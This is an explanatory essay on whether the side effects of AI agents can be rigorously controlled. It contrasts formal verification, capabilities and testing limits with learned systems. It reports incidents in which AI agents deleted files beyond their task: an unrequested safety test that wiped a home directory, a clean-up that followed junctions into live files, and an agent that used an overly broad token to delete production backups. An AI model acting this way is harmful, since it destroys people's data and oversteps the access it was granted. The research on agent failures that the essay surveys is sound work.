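# Whether the side effects of AI systems can be rigorously controlled, and how AI differs here from other software

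## What the question asks

Controlling a computer system's side effects means making sure that it changes what people want it to change and nothing else. For some ordinary programs, engineers can prove mathematically that the code will never write outside a given folder or block of memory. Researchers disagree about whether anything comparable is possible for AI systems, which learn their behaviour from data, act in settings that nobody has fully described, and can alter parts of themselves while they run.

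Suppose the administrator of a nearly full server wants to free up 50 GB. She could use a fixed script, a short list of commands that deletes anything in the cache folder older than 30 days and returns the number of bytes removed. Or she could use an AI agent, here a language model that can issue commands on the server, read the results and issue further commands. She tells the agent to "free up 50 GB" and leaves it to run.

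The script deletes 20 GB of old cache files and stops well short of the target because nothing else fits its rule. The agent deletes the same 20 GB, then searches the rest of the disk and deletes a 30 GB folder called "old_results", which nobody has opened for a year. The folder held the only copy of a finished study. A colleague who read the script beforehand could have worked out which files it might delete, but she could have learned almost nothing about this from the agent's instruction, because the commands did not exist yet. Being able to choose its commands as it worked also let the agent reach the target when the script did not.

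Both halves of the example have real counterparts. Kyoto University lost 77 TB of research data, 34 million files from 14 research groups, after its supplier Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) updated a script meant to delete old log files on the university's supercomputer, The Stack reported. HPE took full responsibility in a letter that the university published in December 2021. According to Silicon Republic's *Software error causes 34m research files to be lost at Kyoto University*, the update overwrote the script while it was running, which left some variables undefined and caused the script to delete the wrong files.

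A more recent case involves an AI agent. Habbe (2026), in *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn*, reported on 30 August 2026 that an AI assistant with a clean-up job had erased 700 GB of a developer's files. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* explains how it happened. The developer, Sebastien Guillemot, wanted a script that would give each of his AI agents its own temporary folder and empty it afterwards. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, began a safety review of the script on its own initiative. One test checked whether the deletion command could hit the home directory, and correctly flagged that as dangerous. The test's clean-up step then reused a variable name and deleted the home directory. Guillemot recovered most of the data.

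In both cases a variable held the wrong contents, so the agent's failure was an ordinary one. HPE's engineers had a better chance to catch the error, because they had the text of their script before they released it. The company admitted a lack of care in the release. In Guillemot's case, the line that caused the damage was part of a test he had not asked for.

### Two senses of "side effect"

In computer science, a side effect is anything a piece of code does beyond returning a value. A function that adds two numbers and returns the sum has none. Writing a file, sending a message and changing a variable that other code relies on are all side effects, which can be called "program side effects". The term does not imply a fault, since deleting files is the purpose of a clean-up script. Programmers keep track of these effects because they make a program's behaviour depend on what happened before.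 If the clean-up script runs twice, the second run starts with different files on the disk. By convention, the definition excludes the time an operation takes, although a slow disk scan can delay everyone else on the server.

In AI safety, an unintended side effect usually means a change in the world that a system causes and that its designers or users did not want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and influential paper on the problem, uses the example of a robot that knocks over a vase. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can penalise the robot for breaking it, but cannot list everything the robot might damage. The paper argues that the designer should have specified something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". It also argues that side effects are likely to be bad on average, because they disturb surroundings that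 people may have arranged to suit themselves.

An effect can be a side effect in one sense but not the other. Suppose the administrator asks for an email when the job is done. Sending it is a program side effect, but she wanted it. Now suppose she gives a program read-only access and asks which folders are safe to remove. It wrongly answers "old_results is a duplicate", so she deletes the folder herself and the study is lost. The program only returned a value, so a proof that it never writes to the disk would be valid but would not have prevented the loss.

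A program's side effects can be recorded, since a machine can log every write. Whether an effect is unwanted is harder to observe, because it depends on what people want. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) describes an agent that books a flight and also signs its user up for a credit card to get a better deal. Some users would be furious and others might be grateful, but the log would look the same. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) gives a similar example of a robot that scratches a wall while pushing a box. The robot may register the scratch but have no information that scratches are bad.

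In practice, people fail to notice the side effects themselves as well as the harm they cause. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or exposed files. Overwriting and other writes made up 44% of them, deletions 39% and leaked secrets 17%. The paper concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise what a command will do to the file system. The deletion of code can go unnoticed for a while, especially if an error message disappears along with it. Collections of incidents show the range of the damage but cannot give a failure rate, because nobody counts the uneventful runs. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a catalogue of failures in coding agents, lists 134 reported issues involving irreversible, unauthorised deletion. It also lists a case of harm that did not involve damage to files, in which $2,400 of computing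 was wasted on a 35 MB dataset.

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, use a narrower definition. They count a behaviour as "unintended" only if it is unsafe, arises from harmless instructions, and reflects coordinated action towards the harmful outcome. They exclude plain mistakes, such as clicking Delete instead of Save, because they expect more capable models to make fewer of them. This definition is a sensible way to isolate one research problem, but it would probably exclude the loss of Guillemot's home directory, and a question about controlling side effects has to cover such losses too.

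### Specifications, boundaries and parts that learn

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. For the server, it might require the system to free at least 50 GB, delete only files inside the cache folder, and leave every other file unchanged. "Free up 50 GB" is not a specification, because it gives the goal but leaves out nearly everything the administrator would object to. She expects some limits, and others merely happen to hold, but nobody has stated or enforced them. Jones and colleagues argue that a complete instruction would have to list every relevant constraint, which is infeasible and would defeat the purpose of giving instructions in ordinary language. One of their cases shows that even a small omission can matter. An agent was asked to create a restricted account on a machine that people log in to remotely. It switched on password logins for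 the whole machine, which undercut the restriction and opened a new route for attackers.

Even a good specification has a system boundary, which separates what a guarantee covers from the environment it makes assumptions about. A guarantee is a proof or a statistical bound that holds under those assumptions. For example, a guarantee that an agent "deletes only inside the cache folder" can fail if the folder contains a link to somewhere else. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes such a case, based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. A developer told a coding agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test folder contained 614 "junctions", Windows entries that look like folders but point to another location. The agent's clean-up followed them and deleted 48,218 live files along with the roughly 7,300 it was supposed to remove.

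A system's permissions can also differ from what its operators assume. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that an agent at the software company PocketOS ran into a credentials problem while working in a test environment. It used an access token that the company had intended for one limited function but that carried broad permissions. With a single call, the agent deleted a storage volume and the backups stored on it. Even valid reasoning from the assumption that the token could do only one thing would not have applied to PocketOS's actual system.

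All of this applies to other software too. AI adds a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written instructions. In the server agent, this is the language model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Ordinary software around the model, often called a harness, passes commands to the server and keeps the log. Engineers can inspect the harness line by line, but they cannot tell from reading the weights which folder the model will pick.

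The model may also change. A component that learns after deployment keeps adjusting to the data it receives in use, as the server agent would if it updated its weights after every complaint from the administrator. Self-modification is a change that a running system makes to its own code, weights or tools, such as an agent rewriting its clean-up tool for later use. After either kind of change, a guarantee for last month's system may not apply to this month's. Even without such changes, the component in use may not be the one that somebody tested. In Guillemot's case, Tom's Hardware reports, Anthropic's harness flagged the script as risky and switched twice to a less capable model mid-job. The outlet suspects that the original model might have caught the clash of variable names, though nobody appears to have checked.

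### Proof, bound, or no known failure

"Under control" can mean at least three things, and the differences between them are large.

The strongest is a proof relative to a model. Engineers describe the program and its surroundings in mathematical terms, write down their assumptions A, and show that every possible run r stays within limits. For the server script, with F as the set of files in the cache folder, the result would have the form

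A ⇒ for every run r, deleted(r) ⊆ F.

A guarantee proved under assumption A holds in every case where A is true, however unlikely the case, but it doesn't cover cases where A is false. A proof about the Kyoto script would presumably have assumed that the script's text would not change while it ran, and the update broke that assumption.

A statistical bound is weaker and often more practical. It puts an upper limit on how often something goes wrong, with a stated degree of confidence. Suppose the server agent completes n independent test runs without deleting anything it should not. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 1,000 clean runs we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A company that runs 1,000 clean-ups a day could still average nearly three failures a day. The bound also assumes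 that the test servers and requests resemble the ones the agent will handle later, and that the agent stays the same.

Sometimes the only evidence of control is that nobody has seen a failure. The script has run for years, or the agent has done well in demonstrations. HPE said it had not been aware of any side effects when it applied the update in Kyoto. How reassuring such a record is depends on how hard anyone has looked for failures. Jones and colleagues built a system that slightly rewords harmless instructions, observes what the agent does and rewords them again. On operating-system tasks, it drew harmful behaviour out of Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, from up to 72.5% of its starting variations. That figure measures the success of a deliberate search, not how often the model fails in ordinary use, but many of those failures would have been hard to find by waiting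 for them to occur.

Control is rigorous here if it takes the form of a proof or a statistical bound with stated assumptions. Rigor is different from safety. A sound bound of one failure in ten is rigorous but useless for most servers, while a system with no guarantee may behave well for decades.

### The dispute

Some people expect rigorous control to carry over to AI because engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, using backups, redundancy and constant checking. Some of them add that a more intelligent system should maintain such protections better than humans do. Others think learning systems differ in kind. They argue that redundancy works well in an aircraft partly because its software is not constantly rewriting itself, whereas a learning system and the world it acts on both keep changing, so no list of things to check is ever complete. The most far-reaching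 version of this view, substrate-needs convergence, is the claim that selection will push self-sustaining AI towards its own physical needs, whatever goals its makers gave it. Still others think the answer depends on the effect in question. They would expect a proof that the server agent cannot delete anything outside the cache folder, provided that a guard, a separate and usually simpler mechanism, checks each command before it reaches the disk, but they would not expect a proof that the agent's reports never mislead the administrator.

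## How a program's side effects are bounded by construction

Checking the server script by reading it is slow and error-prone. Computer scientists have therefore developed methods that build the limit into the program or its surroundings, so that a machine can enforce it. Some reject faulty code before it runs, and others give a running program no way to reach anything outside its limits.

### Functions that cannot write a file

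A pure function always returns the same result for the same arguments and has no program side effects. A function that adds up a list of file sizes is pure, but it would not be if it also deleted the files. A function that looks up the free space on a disk is also impure, because two identical calls may return different results.

Purity is hard to check by eye in a large program, since a side effect may hide in any of the other functions that a function calls. An effect system does the bookkeeping. In many programming languages a function has a type, which states what kind of value goes in and what kind comes out. An effect system adds a list of the effects that the function may have when it runs. Each entry gives a kind of effect, such as "read" or "write", and a region it applies to, such as the disk. Two functions on the server might have these types, with the effects in braces:

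```
writeFile : (Name, Text)  → Unit       ! {write disk}
choose    : List FileInfo → List Name  ! {}
```

The function `writeFile` takes a name and some text, writes a file, and returns "Unit", meaning nothing of interest. The function `choose` takes a list of names, sizes and dates and returns the names of the files to delete. Its braces are empty because the administrator wants it to pick the files without touching the disk.

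Now suppose a programmer adds a line to `choose` that saves its choices to a log by calling `writeFile`. The compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, collects the effects of everything that `choose` calls and compares them with the declared list. The rule is

effects of the body ⊆ effects in the type.

The body now has the effect {write disk}, but the list of allowed effects is empty, so the compiler rejects the program. The check covers every possible input because it does not depend on what is in the list of files. The programmer could get around the check by adding {write disk} to the type of `choose`, but then every function that calls `choose` would need the same addition, and her colleagues would probably notice.

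Effect systems can ignore effects that no other part of the program can observe. If `choose` sorts its list in temporary memory that nothing else can reach, its type can stay the same. Effect systems also reject some programs that would never perform a disallowed effect. The compiler would reject the new line even if it were under a condition that was never true, because Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gets all such cases right.

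Few widely used languages track effects in general. Java tracks only certain exceptions, the error signals that a function may raise. Haskell marks input and output in a function's type, but it also lets a programmer hide them, so the guarantee depends on nobody having done so. Even if the list of effects for `choose` is correctly empty, `choose` could usually still run for a week or use up the server's memory, because most effect systems do not count running time or memory use as effects.

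### The frame rule

When a function's job is to write to memory, it is more useful to know which memory it leaves unchanged than to know that it writes. Checking every other cell separately would be impractical in a large program. Separation logic, a system for proving things about programs, avoids this with an inference called the frame rule.

The rule uses statements of the form {P} C {Q}. This means that if P is true before the command C runs, Q is true after it finishes. In separation logic it also means that C touches no existing memory except the part that P describes. The expression x ↦ 3 describes a piece of memory with a single cell, at address x, containing 3. The expression P \* R means that the memory splits into two parts with no cell in common, where P is true of one part and R is true of the other. The frame rule is then:

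from {P} C {Q} infer {P \* R} C {Q \* R}, if C changes no variable in R.

The command [x] := 5 stores 5 in the cell at address x. A second cell, at address y, contains 7.

1. Consider only the cell that the command uses: {x ↦ 3} [x] := 5 {x ↦ 5}.
2. Let R be y ↦ 7.
3. Check the condition. The command changes the contents of a cell, but the variables x and y still hold the same addresses.
4. Apply the rule: {x ↦ 3 \* y ↦ 7} [x] := 5 {x ↦ 5 \* y ↦ 7}.

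The second cell still contains 7, and nobody had to examine how the command treats it. The step would be the same if R described a billion cells.

The star guarantees that x and y are different addresses. If we knew only that the cell at x contains 3 and the cell at y contains 3, x and y might be the same address, and storing 5 at x would then change what is at y. The condition on variables excludes commands such as y := y + 1. This command changes no cell, but afterwards y is the address of a different cell, which may contain a different value.

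The same reasoning would work for files if the cache folder and the rest of the disk were separate. In the case TechRadar described, the junctions made the two overlap, so a proof that assumed they were separate would have guaranteed nothing.

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) write in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* that separation logic, which lets people reason about separate regions of memory independently, made it practical to verify programs that rely heavily on memory addresses. They worked with Iris, a modern separation logic that also covers programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Other researchers have used Iris to prove that the core of the Rust programming language is safe, including standard library code that Rust's own checks do not cover.

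### Access to one folder

Unlike effect systems and separation logic, process isolation does not require anyone to analyse the program. An operating system runs each program as a process with its own set of memory addresses, which the hardware translates into physical locations. Only the kernel, the part of the operating system with unrestricted access to the machine, can change the translation, so a process cannot even refer to another process's memory. A process can delete a file only through the kernel, which can block the deletion.

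Most operating systems decide such requests largely by looking at who started the program. If the administrator starts the clean-up script, it can delete anything that she can delete, including "old_results". Capabilities allow a much tighter limit. A capability is a token that a process cannot forge. It identifies one object and carries the right to do certain things to it, and the process can act only on objects for which it holds a capability. For the server script, this could work as follows:

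1. A small launcher program obtains a capability for the cache folder, with the right to list and delete the files in it.
2. The launcher starts the script in a new process. It passes on that capability and one for returning the number of bytes removed, and nothing else.
3. The script asks the kernel to delete "old.log" in the folder that its capability identifies. The kernel checks the capability and deletes the file.
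4. Because of a mistake in a variable, the script asks to delete "old_results" in a colleague's folder. It holds no capability for that folder, so the request fails.

This gives deleted(r) ⊆ F for every run r, where F is again the set of files in the cache folder. The result doesn't depend on the script's text, so it would still hold if an update overwrote the script while it was running, as happened in Kyoto. It does require that the kernel and the launcher work correctly and that no link inside the folder leads out of it. The script can still delete every file in F, including the recent ones. Sandboxes for AI agents rely on similar restrictions.

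The limit is only as tight as the person who issues the capability makes it, and an overly broad capability would leave the same gap as PocketOS's access token.

### The seL4 proof

A bug in the kernel can undo all of this, because the kernel can write anywhere. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) set out to show that one kernel had no such bugs. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers moved as much as possible out of the kernel and into ordinary processes. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is close to raw machine instructions.

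The team wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do in response to each request or hardware event. They then proved that the C code "refines" it, so that the code never does anything the specification does not allow. The proof compares states of the running code, s, with states of the specification, σ, using a relation R that holds when the two match. For every step of the code, the team had to show:

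if R(s, σ) and the code can go from s to s′, then the specification allows a step from σ to some σ′ with R(s′, σ′).

If the specification and the C code start in matching states, they still match after any number of steps. The team linked the specification to the code in two stages, through a more detailed design. Their only assumption about user programs is that these programs can change only the memory open to them, so the result covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. It also means that the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an infinite loop, as long as the assumptions hold.

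Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, with 11 spent on seL4 and 9 on reusable tools and libraries. It is 200,000 lines long and is written in Isabelle, a program that checks each logical step. Klein and colleagues estimated that proving another similar kernel would take six person-years.

Most of the work went into invariants, facts about the kernel's data that every operation has to preserve. The team proved more than 150 of them. If the kernel stores its waiting tasks in a linked list, for example, the team had to show that the list's own code keeps it in order and that no other code in the kernel accidentally damages it. Around 80% of the properties they proved were about preserving invariants, so program side effects accounted for much of the effort of the proof.

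Early use of the kernel had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof then revealed another 144. Many were typos or misreadings of the specification, and a good number could have crashed the kernel or created security holes.

In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and cache management worked correctly. They also left out the code that starts the kernel, so the proof covered 7,500 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that the team no longer had to trust the compiler, because they had proved that the machine code matched the C code. They had also proved that the kernel enforces its access rules correctly and can stop information passing between processes. The proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. The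 team still assumed that the assembly code, start-up code, caches and hardware worked correctly. The group has since extended the work to more types of hardware (Trustworthy Systems, *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*).

seL4 is a good basis for the one-folder script because all but one of its six system calls require a capability. But seL4 does not provide folders, so a separate file server would have to, and the script would hold a capability for sending messages to that server. The kernel delivers each message with a number that the sender cannot forge, which the server can use to determine which folder the script may use. The seL4 proof covers the delivery of that number but not the file server, which would need its own proof before anyone could be sure that it deletes only what it should.

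The 2009 paper addresses the objection that such a proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. It concedes that the specification may not describe what users expect, but responds that the specification is a third of the size of the C code and easier to think about, and that whole classes of bugs are gone.

### Where verified software still failed

The obvious way to test a proof about software is to try to break the software. In 2011, researchers published the results of a three-year search for compiler bugs using Csmith, a tool they had built to generate random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was almost certainly wrong. They found bugs in every compiler they tried and reported 325 in total, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM,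 two of the most widely used.

One of the compilers was CompCert, which comes with a proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. Csmith's developers found six errors in its front end, the part that first reads the C code, which the proof did not cover. One error made CompCert translate a comparison that should always have been true into code that returned false. Two further bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. The description left out the maximum size of a number in one kind of instruction, so CompCert sometimes produced invalid instructions, which the next tool in the chain caught. The testers also found a handful of crashes.

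In every compiler they tested except CompCert, the testers found bugs in the middle stage, which rearranges the code to make it faster. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which they could not find any wrong translations, even after about six years of processor time. This is strong evidence that CompCert's proof worked where it applied, because the testers had no stake in it and their method had found bugs in every other compiler.

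For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, most of them in what they call the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.

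| Place | System | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | Verdi | 8: crashing on a partly received request; letting a client slip in extra commands; crashing on an incomplete log; losing data if a crash interrupts a snapshot; ignoring a snapshot after a failed attempt to open it; crashing on a large message; ceasing to respond when a message is too large to send; running out of stack memory when another server is far behind |
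| Shim layer | Chapar | 3: applying a duplicated message twice; never recovering from a lost message; mixing leftovers of a failed message into later ones |
| Verification tools | IronFleet | 3: accepting incorrect programs when certain libraries were incompatible; accepting them when a signal interrupted the check; a library fault that prevented checking altogether |
| Specification | IronFleet | 1: no requirement to carry out each request exactly once |
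| Specification | Chapar | 1: a test of a client program that could never fail |
| Verified protocols | All three | 0 |

The three systems were research prototypes and 16 is a small sample, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Still, Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. This is impressive because they looked specifically for such errors and report that mature unverified systems have many.

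Several of the bugs came from false assumptions about the environment. Chapar's algorithms depended on a reliable network, but its servers sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Verdi ran out of stack memory inside a function that its developers had generated from verified code. The proof covered what the function returns but not how much memory it needs.

IronFleet's specification did not require the code to carry out each request only once, but the code did so anyway, so the omission did no harm at the time. To show why it mattered, Fonseca and colleagues disabled this behavior by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that, as they understood the property they had proved, it did not include this requirement. The two groups disagreed about what a user could expect from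 the same specification.

### Effects outside the model

Some effects occur below the level that the proof describes. Rowhammer, which researchers described in 2014, is a weakness in memory chips that store bits as electrical charges in closely packed rows. Accessing one row often enough in quick succession can disturb the charges in a neighbouring row and flip some of its bits. By reading its own memory, a program can therefore change memory that it has no permission to write to. In the example of the two cells, repeatedly reading x could change the 7 at y. The frame rule remains valid for memory whose cells are independent, but the cells in these chips are not fully independent.

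Spectre, an attack made public in January 2018, exploits the way processors save time. When a program reaches a condition, such as "if this position is inside the list, read it", the processor often predicts the answer and carries on. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work can leave traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker can infer what the processor read, such as a password from another part of memory, by measuring how quickly it fetches different items.

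The program in this example never reads past the end of the list, at least as its language defines reading. The leak happens through timing, which the usual definition of a side effect leaves out. Even a pure function with an empty list of effects could leak a secret this way. The 2014 seL4 paper partly allows for this problem, since its proof about information passing between processes relies on extra assumptions about the hardware. Engineers can respond to an attack like Spectre by changing the hardware or by adding timing to the model, but a richer model still covers only the effects somebody thought to include.

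### Whether AI makes proofs cheaper

Most organisations would not spend twenty person-years on a small kernel. Until recently, AI did little to reduce that effort. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) cites an earlier attempt with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash that covered only 38% of the proofs for a verified file system.

Newer models do much better. Kan and colleagues removed the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas, the smaller theorems that make up a large proof, from the four core parts of Iris but kept their statements. They then gave the lemmas to a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7. The proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) checked each attempt, and if it failed, the agent received the error message and tried again, up to 30 times per lemma. The agent proved all 4,257 in about 380 hours of model time, 79% of them at the first attempt. It averaged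 under six minutes per lemma, whereas a difficult one can take an expert hours or days.

The agent might have remembered the published proofs. Kan and colleagues cut it off from the internet and from the project's history, and they report that its proofs differ from the originals except where a lemma is trivial. They also had it prove 72 lemmas that nobody had proved in Lean, another proof assistant. Coq proofs of the corresponding material already existed, though, which weakens this second piece of evidence.

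*Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) sets a harder task. Agents had to write both the code and the proofs for 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent completed 27 projects, and every agent failed on the same 10. Many of the failures involved invariants that span several parts of a project. The agents tended to tackle each specification separately when they needed to build up shared lemmas first, whereas in Iris, human experts had already worked out which lemmas to prove. This weakness is worrying for anyone who hopes to automate a project like seL4, where invariants took up most of the effort.

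Proofs are also getting cheaper. *RAIN* (2026) describes a specialised agent that proved a similar share of theorems to general coding agents at 17% to 49% lower cost, depending on the comparison. The agent also proved over 90% of the theorems in a project published after the models it used were released. Inc. Russia reported that another AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500, when a similar job had previously taken three specialists five months.

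Users don't have to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a separate program checks the proof. In Lean, this checker is a small piece of code called the kernel. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written its kernel in several languages and can compare the results. The checker also has to make sure that the agent proves the right statement. Kan and colleagues blocked edits that left a proof unfinished or assumed the conclusion, and checked that the agent had not altered or dropped any lemma.

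Someone still has to write the specification, as Metz explains in a *Cyber Defence* report on start-ups that hope to verify software in hours or days. Ye and colleagues reviewed all of their specifications by hand but missed several errors, which they later caught by letting agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the sample code was wrong. That works for contradictions, but it would not have caught the gap in IronFleet, where the specification could be satisfied but required too little.

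June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run the company Proofcraft, warn that automating specifications with AI could give developers a false sense of security, Inc. Russia reports. If one tool generates the specification, the code and the proof from the same wrong interpretation of what people want, all three may agree and still be wrong. So far, AI has greatly reduced the work of proving statements that people have already written down. There is much less evidence that it can determine what those statements should be.

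### What happens after the effect

All of these methods work at an interface, a fixed set of operations that somebody designed, such as the functions in a language or the requests that a kernel accepts. The designers can state what each operation does, so a proof can cover them all. Nobody has a similar list of what can happen in an office or a factory after a program deletes a file or sends a message.

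Restricting a program's interface is enough to prevent some kinds of harm. The script can destroy "old_results" only by deleting or overwriting it, and it can do neither if its only capability is for the cache folder. This protection holds however little anyone knows about the study or its value.

Other kinds of harm come from operations the script is allowed to perform. Suppose the cache folder holds resized product pictures for an online shop. The script deletes them, as it should, and the shop's software has to recreate thousands of pictures at once, so the site slows down and customers leave. The proof still holds, because every deleted file was in F. To rule out the lost sales, someone would have to extend the model to include the shop's software and how customers react to a slow site.

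The seL4 kernel, which has a much better proof than most, can ensure that only one program can send commands to a particular device. This doesn't limit the commands' effects outside the computer. If the device is a valve, for example, the damage from opening it at the wrong moment depends on what is in the pipe.

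## What the record of ordinary software shows about predictability

Few programs come with a proof like seL4's. People trust most software because its developers tested it and it has worked so far. How well that record predicts a program's future behavior depends on what the program does in cases nobody has tried.

### The gaps between tests

In June 1985, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the US Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. He wrote eight essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), explaining why he expected the initiative's software to be untrustworthy.

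Parnas's argument starts from a difference between software and most older kinds of engineering. Traditional engineers mostly deal with continuous behaviour, where a small change in the input causes a correspondingly small change in the output. Suppose an engineer loads a steel beam with 10 tonnes and then 12, and it bends by 20 mm and 24 mm. She can be confident that it will bend by about 22 mm under 11 tonnes. If she knows that the output f changes by at most L per unit of input, then

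|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|,

so a test at x limits what can happen at every nearby y.

Programs generally have no such limit. The server script keeps a file that is exactly 30 days old and deletes one that is a second older. The programmer intended that jump, but a mistake can create an unwanted one anywhere. For example, if a program stores a measurement as a 16-bit whole number, with one bit for the sign, the largest value it can hold is 32,767. The program may work perfectly up to that value and crash at 32,768. Testers who tried 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 would see nothing wrong.

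Testing software on every possible input is rarely feasible. A function that takes just two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need about 10²² years. Parnas points out that engineers could test early digital devices exhaustively because the devices had few states. Computer hardware has many more, but it largely consists of copies of small circuits that engineers can check one at a time. Software has even more states and very little repetition.

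Physical systems can also change abruptly, as when an overloaded beam snaps. Parnas's claim about continuity applies only within a component's normal operating range, but engineers usually know roughly where that range ends. In a program, by contrast, behavior may change abruptly at every condition and size limit.

He saw two partial remedies, which were to build programs from small modules and to replace continuous mathematics with logic. The proofs he had seen by 1985 covered programs of well under 500 lines, so seL4 shows how much the second remedy has advanced since then. His argument explains why untested cases are risky, but it doesn't show that reliable software is impossible.

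Parnas also argued that so much software works well enough to use because programmers improve it by trial and error. Companies release a program once they are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy management, and repairs continue after release. The US Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to make repairs. A missile defence system would have had no realistic test beforehand and no time for repairs during a war.

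### How much a clean record can prove

Testers can get around the lack of continuity by drawing test cases at random from the conditions of actual use. They then learn nothing certain about any untested case, but they can put a limit on how often the program fails. The limit for a test without failures follows in three steps:

1. Assume that the program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT).
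2. Find the rate at which such a clean run would have only a small chance, α, of happening: e^(−λT) = α.
3. Take logarithms to get λ = −ln(α)/T.

A true rate higher than this would make a clean run even less likely. So after T hours without failure, we can say with confidence 1 − α that λ is below −ln(α)/T. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so the bound is about 3/T, the hourly version of the 3/n rule for the server agent.

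Aviation authorities expect catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to be so rare that engineers usually aim for less than one in a billion flight hours. To support that figure at 95% confidence, testers would need

T = 3.0 / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours,

or about 342,000 years, without a single failure. They could share the hours among 1,000 identical copies, but the test would still take 342 years.

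Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or one failure every ten billion hours on average. Testers with one unit would expect to wait 1,141,550 years to see it fail once, and even with 10,000 units they would expect to wait 114 years. A single failure would also be too little data for a good estimate.

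Butler and Finelli then examined possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how a program's reliability improves as programmers fix its bugs. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six rounds of repair. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation-style target after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug would be harder to find than the last, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

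Another shortcut is redundancy, where three teams write separate versions of a program and the system goes with the majority. If each version has a probability p of one in a million of failing on a given input, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together with a probability of about 3p², or 3 in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Programmers working separately had made some of the same mistakes, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

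Engineers can't easily rule out shared failures by testing, either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, they would fail together about once in three billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no shared failures, and engineers who assumed independence would underestimate the rate of shared failures by a factor of more than 300.

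If a system receives only one input per day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. Such testing might suit a simple daily clean-up script, but testers would still need realistic inputs and a quick way to tell whether each result was right.

All these figures assume a constant failure rate. Butler and Finelli note that if the rate changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in time, which takes even more testing. An agent that keeps learning in use would have a changing failure rate.

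### How aviation manages without a number

The main standard for developing airliner software, DO-178C (2011), does not require developers to demonstrate a failure rate. It also gives no guidance on predicting reliability from data such as how quickly developers find defects, because the available methods, in words quoted by *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". IEC 61508, a more general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

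DO-178C relies on controlling how people write, check and change the software. Engineers assign the software a level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The developers write requirements and link each one to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must remove or account for any code they find that serves no requirement. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must do many of the checks.

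The standard also asks how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If the server script had to meet this standard, its rule might be "delete the file if it is in the cache folder and older than 30 days". Three tests would be enough:

| In the cache folder | Older than 30 days | Result |
|---|---|---|
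| Yes | Yes | Delete |
| No | Yes | Keep |
| Yes | No | Keep |

Comparing the first two rows shows that location matters, and comparing the first and third shows that age does too. If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the last two tests would fail. The tests would not show whether 30 days was the right limit.

After release, developers must work out what each change could affect and repeat the relevant checks. They also record reported problems and use those records to improve the software.

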